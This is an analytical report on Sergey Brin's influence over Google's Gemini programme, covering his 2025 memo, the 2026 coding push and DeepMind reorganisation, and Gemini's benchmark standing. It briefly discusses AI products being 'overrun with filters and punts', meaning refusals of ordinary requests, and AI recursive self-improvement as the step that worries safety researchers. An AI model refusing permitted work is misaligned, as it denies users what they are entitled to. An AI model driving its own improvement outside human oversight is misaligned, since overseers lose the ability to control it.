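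### The February 2025 memo

Brin began by praising two years of work on Gemini. He then wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely", and that Google had the ingredients to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He followed this with nine short points of advice, the first about code.

Brin's second point was that, in his experience, about 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity". He wrote that some people worked much longer but could burn out or lose creativity. He called the few who did "the bare minimum to get by" unproductive and "highly demoralizing to everyone else". He offered no evidence beyond his own experience, which was atypical because he could choose what to work on and had no staff to manage.

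He also recommended being in the office "at least every week day". With a 60-hour week, that means 12-hour days for anyone who doesn't work weekends. He wanted people working on the same thing to sit together because he thought people communicate far better in person. He asked Google to minimise reporting lines "across countries, cities, and buildings", which implicitly criticised the structure of Google DeepMind, then split between London and California.

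Several points concerned engineering habits. Brin wanted fast internal tools, and complained of waiting 20 minutes to run a little Python on Borg, the system that runs jobs in Google's data centres. He didn't want anyone training a separate model for a task that a well-worded prompt could handle. He also wanted researchers to test many ideas on small models and keep those whose advantage grew with scale. He warned that working too much at large scale led to "minor tweaking", overfitting to the tests that teams use to score models, and "checkpoint sniping".

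A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, and sniping presumably means choosing the copy that scores best. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the test has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will on average be almost 1.9 points above the checkpoints' true level. A team that reports that score will seem to have improved its model, but the gain will be due to chance.

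Brin's last point was that Google "can't keep building nanny products". He thought Google should trust its users and that its products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" ("punts" presumably means refusals or evasive answers). The Verge took this as an apparent push to remove Gemini's guardrails, which is a fair reading of a vague passage. Brin did not say whether he meant filters that block harmless questions, such as one about an election, or filters that block instructions for making a weapon.

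Brin did not mention safety, misuse or losing control of an AI system in the memo. The closest he came was his complaint about filters. The memo was short and about productivity, and other people at Google were responsible for safety. But he also predicted in it that AI would start to improve itself, the step that worries many safety researchers most, and he treated this only as a reason to get better at coding.

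Some employees told The Verge it was ironic for Brin to recommend 12-hour days when he and Page had arguably left Google rudderless in 2019, just before the AI boom. In August 2026, an unnamed Google DeepMind engineer raised a more practical objection in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). The engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that constantly telling people to do so "usually doesn't work that well" because they burn out. The engineer did not say who had told them to. Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work, which doesn't really answer the complaint, since people who are excited about their work can still be exhausted by it.

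### Why Brin put code first

In agentic coding, a model receives a task such as fixing a fault in a large program. It reads the relevant files, plans a change, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, with little help from a person. A model can be good at writing short pieces of code and still be poor at this, because small mistakes accumulate over a long task. This is why the ability to notice and correct errors matters so much. In a hypothetical case, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a task of 50 independent steps without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.98^50). If it caught and repaired three-quarters of its mistakes, the error rate per step would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and the success rate would rise to about 78%.

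Brin saw Gemini's coding ability as a route to AGI as well as a product to sell. "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself," he wrote in the memo, adding that people would probably have to help a lot at first. AI researchers spend much of their time writing programs, running experiments and analysing the results, so a model that does this well should speed up work on its successor, which should do it better still. This process, in which AI systems do more and more of the research behind the next systems, is called recursive self-improvement. Brin therefore wanted Gemini to work well on Google's own code, and wanted his colleagues to become the world's most efficient coders and AI scientists by using it.

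The argument is plausible, but faster coding alone isn't enough for a takeoff. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then goes about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)). Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the team would still have to decide what to try and wait for training runs to finish. AI would have to help with those too, and training runs need chips, which Google was short of.

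Brin put code first in February 2025, but the engineer who complained to Nolan about 60-hour weeks also said Google failed to prioritize Gemini's coding that summer. The engineer said the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals pulled ahead in coding and agents. According to CEO Interviews, Brin conceded at AGI House in 2026 that Google had been "a little bit late" in focusing on coding. Either he did not press the point hard enough or the people who allocated resources did not do as he wished, so his influence in 2025 was evidently less than his shareholding would suggest.

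### The push of April 2026

By April 2026 Anthropic had moved ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. Brin addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall that month and urged Google DeepMind to move faster, one person familiar with his remarks told Reuters. In August Reuters reported that he had been telling key staff for several months that they needed to catch up.

In another memo that April, he reportedly ordered Gemini's engineers to use Google's internal agents, which went further than the 2025 recommendations. The order makes some technical sense, because outside models can't learn Google's private code from public examples, and engineers who rely on an agent every day soon find out where it fails.

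Google formed a team to close the gap with Anthropic in agentic coding. The newsletter savvymonk, relaying a report by The Information, wrote that staff called it a "strike team" and that Brin was "personally leading" it. But the newsletter also named Sebastian Borgeaud as the leader. Borgeaud, a research engineer who had previously run Gemini's pre-training, now reported to Kavukcuoglu and Brin. This second account is more specific and probably more accurate. Even so, having Borgeaud report to him was a change for Brin, who officially managed nobody.

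By then, Brin was getting things done through Kavukcuoglu. When Brin wanted chips for a team, a researcher hired or an employee moved, he messaged Kavukcuoglu, according to The Information, which interviewed nine current and former employees who had worked directly with Kavukcuoglu. Brin did not need the authority to allocate chips himself as long as Kavukcuoglu, who had it, acted on his requests.

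One of Reuters' sources said that Brin had used his "implicit power" as co-founder to push resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement. That claim rests on one unnamed person, but it fits the 2025 memo and Brin's remarks at AGI House. It is unknown how many chips or people he moved. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his recent involvement and would not make him available for an interview.

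### The reorganisation of 5 August 2026

On 5 August Pichai announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and become the division's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over its daily operations as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and nobody succeeded Hassabis as chief executive. According to 9to5Google (2026), Kavukcuoglu's job covers the development of Gemini, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions.

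Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, left the same day after 27 years. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior engineer, were starting a company called Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's aim as automating research in machine learning, science and engineering, which is close to what Brin wanted Google to do. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power, so the parting seems to have been friendly, though Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely in a company's financial interest.

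Noam Shazeer, whom Google had rehired at great expense in 2024, had already left for OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week. Earlier in 2026, Dean, Vinyals, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu had spoken together as Gemini's leaders in a conversation published by The Transcript Desk, but by mid-August only Kavukcuoglu remained.

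Google presented the change as a promotion for Hassabis and a way to move faster. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) contains both men's messages to staff. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier". The blogger Gruber (2026) pointed out that Pichai used the word "momentum" in three of his 30 sentences. Investors were less confident, and Alphabet's shares fell by 4% or 5%.

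The Financial Times read the reorganisation as Brin tightening his control, and there is some support for this. One of Reuters' sources said that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu. Brin was also used to messaging Kavukcuoglu, who now ran the whole division. Kavukcuoglu worked in Mountain View, so the reorganisation shortened the reporting lines that Brin had complained about in 2025.

But much of the shift had happened earlier. Hassabis handed management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after starting it in 2023, two people told Reuters. In June 2025, Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, a role reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Five people said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year before the reorganisation. Pichai also gained, because the head of the division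 now reported to him without a chief executive's independence. Google's cloud managers, who had quarrelled with DeepMind over chips, expected to benefit too.

Reuters spoke to seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development and did not report that Brin had ordered the change. He very probably approved of it, and the change very probably made it easier for him to get his way. It is less clear that he caused it, because Google had a late model and, as one engineer told Nolan, usually responds to such trouble with "a huge reorg".

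Staff talked mostly about whether power was moving from London to Mountain View. Three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan that it was, and that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. According to two of Reuters' sources, however, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff the day after the announcement that several non-technical teams were moving from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

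### The converted kitchen

In September 2026 Business Insider described where Brin was working, based on interviews with eight current and former employees. The Brazilian technology site Canaltech summarised the report in *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini* (Fischer, 2026). Brin, Kavukcuoglu and other important members of the Gemini team worked in what had been a small staff kitchen in the Gradient Canopy building in Mountain View. The teams working on Gemini's coding abilities sat nearby. Fischer calls the room an improvised command centre and writes that Brin was directly involved in technical and strategic decisions, though he held no executive post.

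Where Brin sat is the most reliable part of this account, since eight people are very unlikely to be wrong about it. In 2023, employees had described him sitting next to researchers and discussing loss curves. In 2026, he was sitting with the head of the programme and near the teams working on the problem he cared about most. His role in decisions is less clear. Fischer's summary gives no example of a decision that was Brin's own, and Brin had played down his effect on Gemini only a few months earlier.

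One of Nolan's sources was impressed by how "incredibly hands-on" Brin was, and could not remember ever seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google responded that Hassabis was often in the London office, visited Mountain View regularly and covered both time zones. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, who ran a division from another continent, but it may explain why some engineers saw Brin as the more present of the two.

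### Whether Gemini got better

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Reviewers praised its reasoning and coding, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's model had been on top "for a brief moment". Brin had been working with the Gemini teams for almost three years when it came out, and he may deserve some of the credit.

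Google did not keep its lead. It announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but missed that deadline and another in mid-July. Nolan counts three missed deadlines in all. Reuters reported that internal tests had shown the model still behind its rivals in areas such as coding. In August, Google's strongest released model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies on Artificial Analysis's index of overall performance. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and agents.

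Brin was present both when Google rose and when it fell behind, so his presence alone can't explain either. His influence also seems to have grown most after Google had lost its lead. Simply comparing his influence with Google's position would therefore make him look harmful, even if he became more involved because Google was behind.

Reuters' sources mostly blamed problems that predated Brin's push. Two said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for coding. Four said that bureaucracy made Google slower to release models than smaller rivals. Google declined to comment on these claims, though Pichai had told analysts in July that the company would keep expanding its infrastructure to relieve its chip shortage.

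Brin could plausibly help with some of this. As a co-founder, he is hard to refuse when he wants chips for the coding team, and he can settle an argument between project leaders or push a manager to drop a rule. But any chips he wins for recursive self-improvement have to come from another project, and having one more powerful person involved may also add to the disagreements. Long hours may have produced more work, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan also described burnout, and Google was losing people to rivals that could offer shares before going public.

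The next model, Gemini 4, did better. Google had begun training it by August, and on 13 October published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, about a model in the new family. By December Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models, along with the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reorganisation came too late to have started this work. The coding team was formed in the spring, early enough to have made a difference, but no public account describes what it contributed to Gemini 4 or what Brin contributed to the team.
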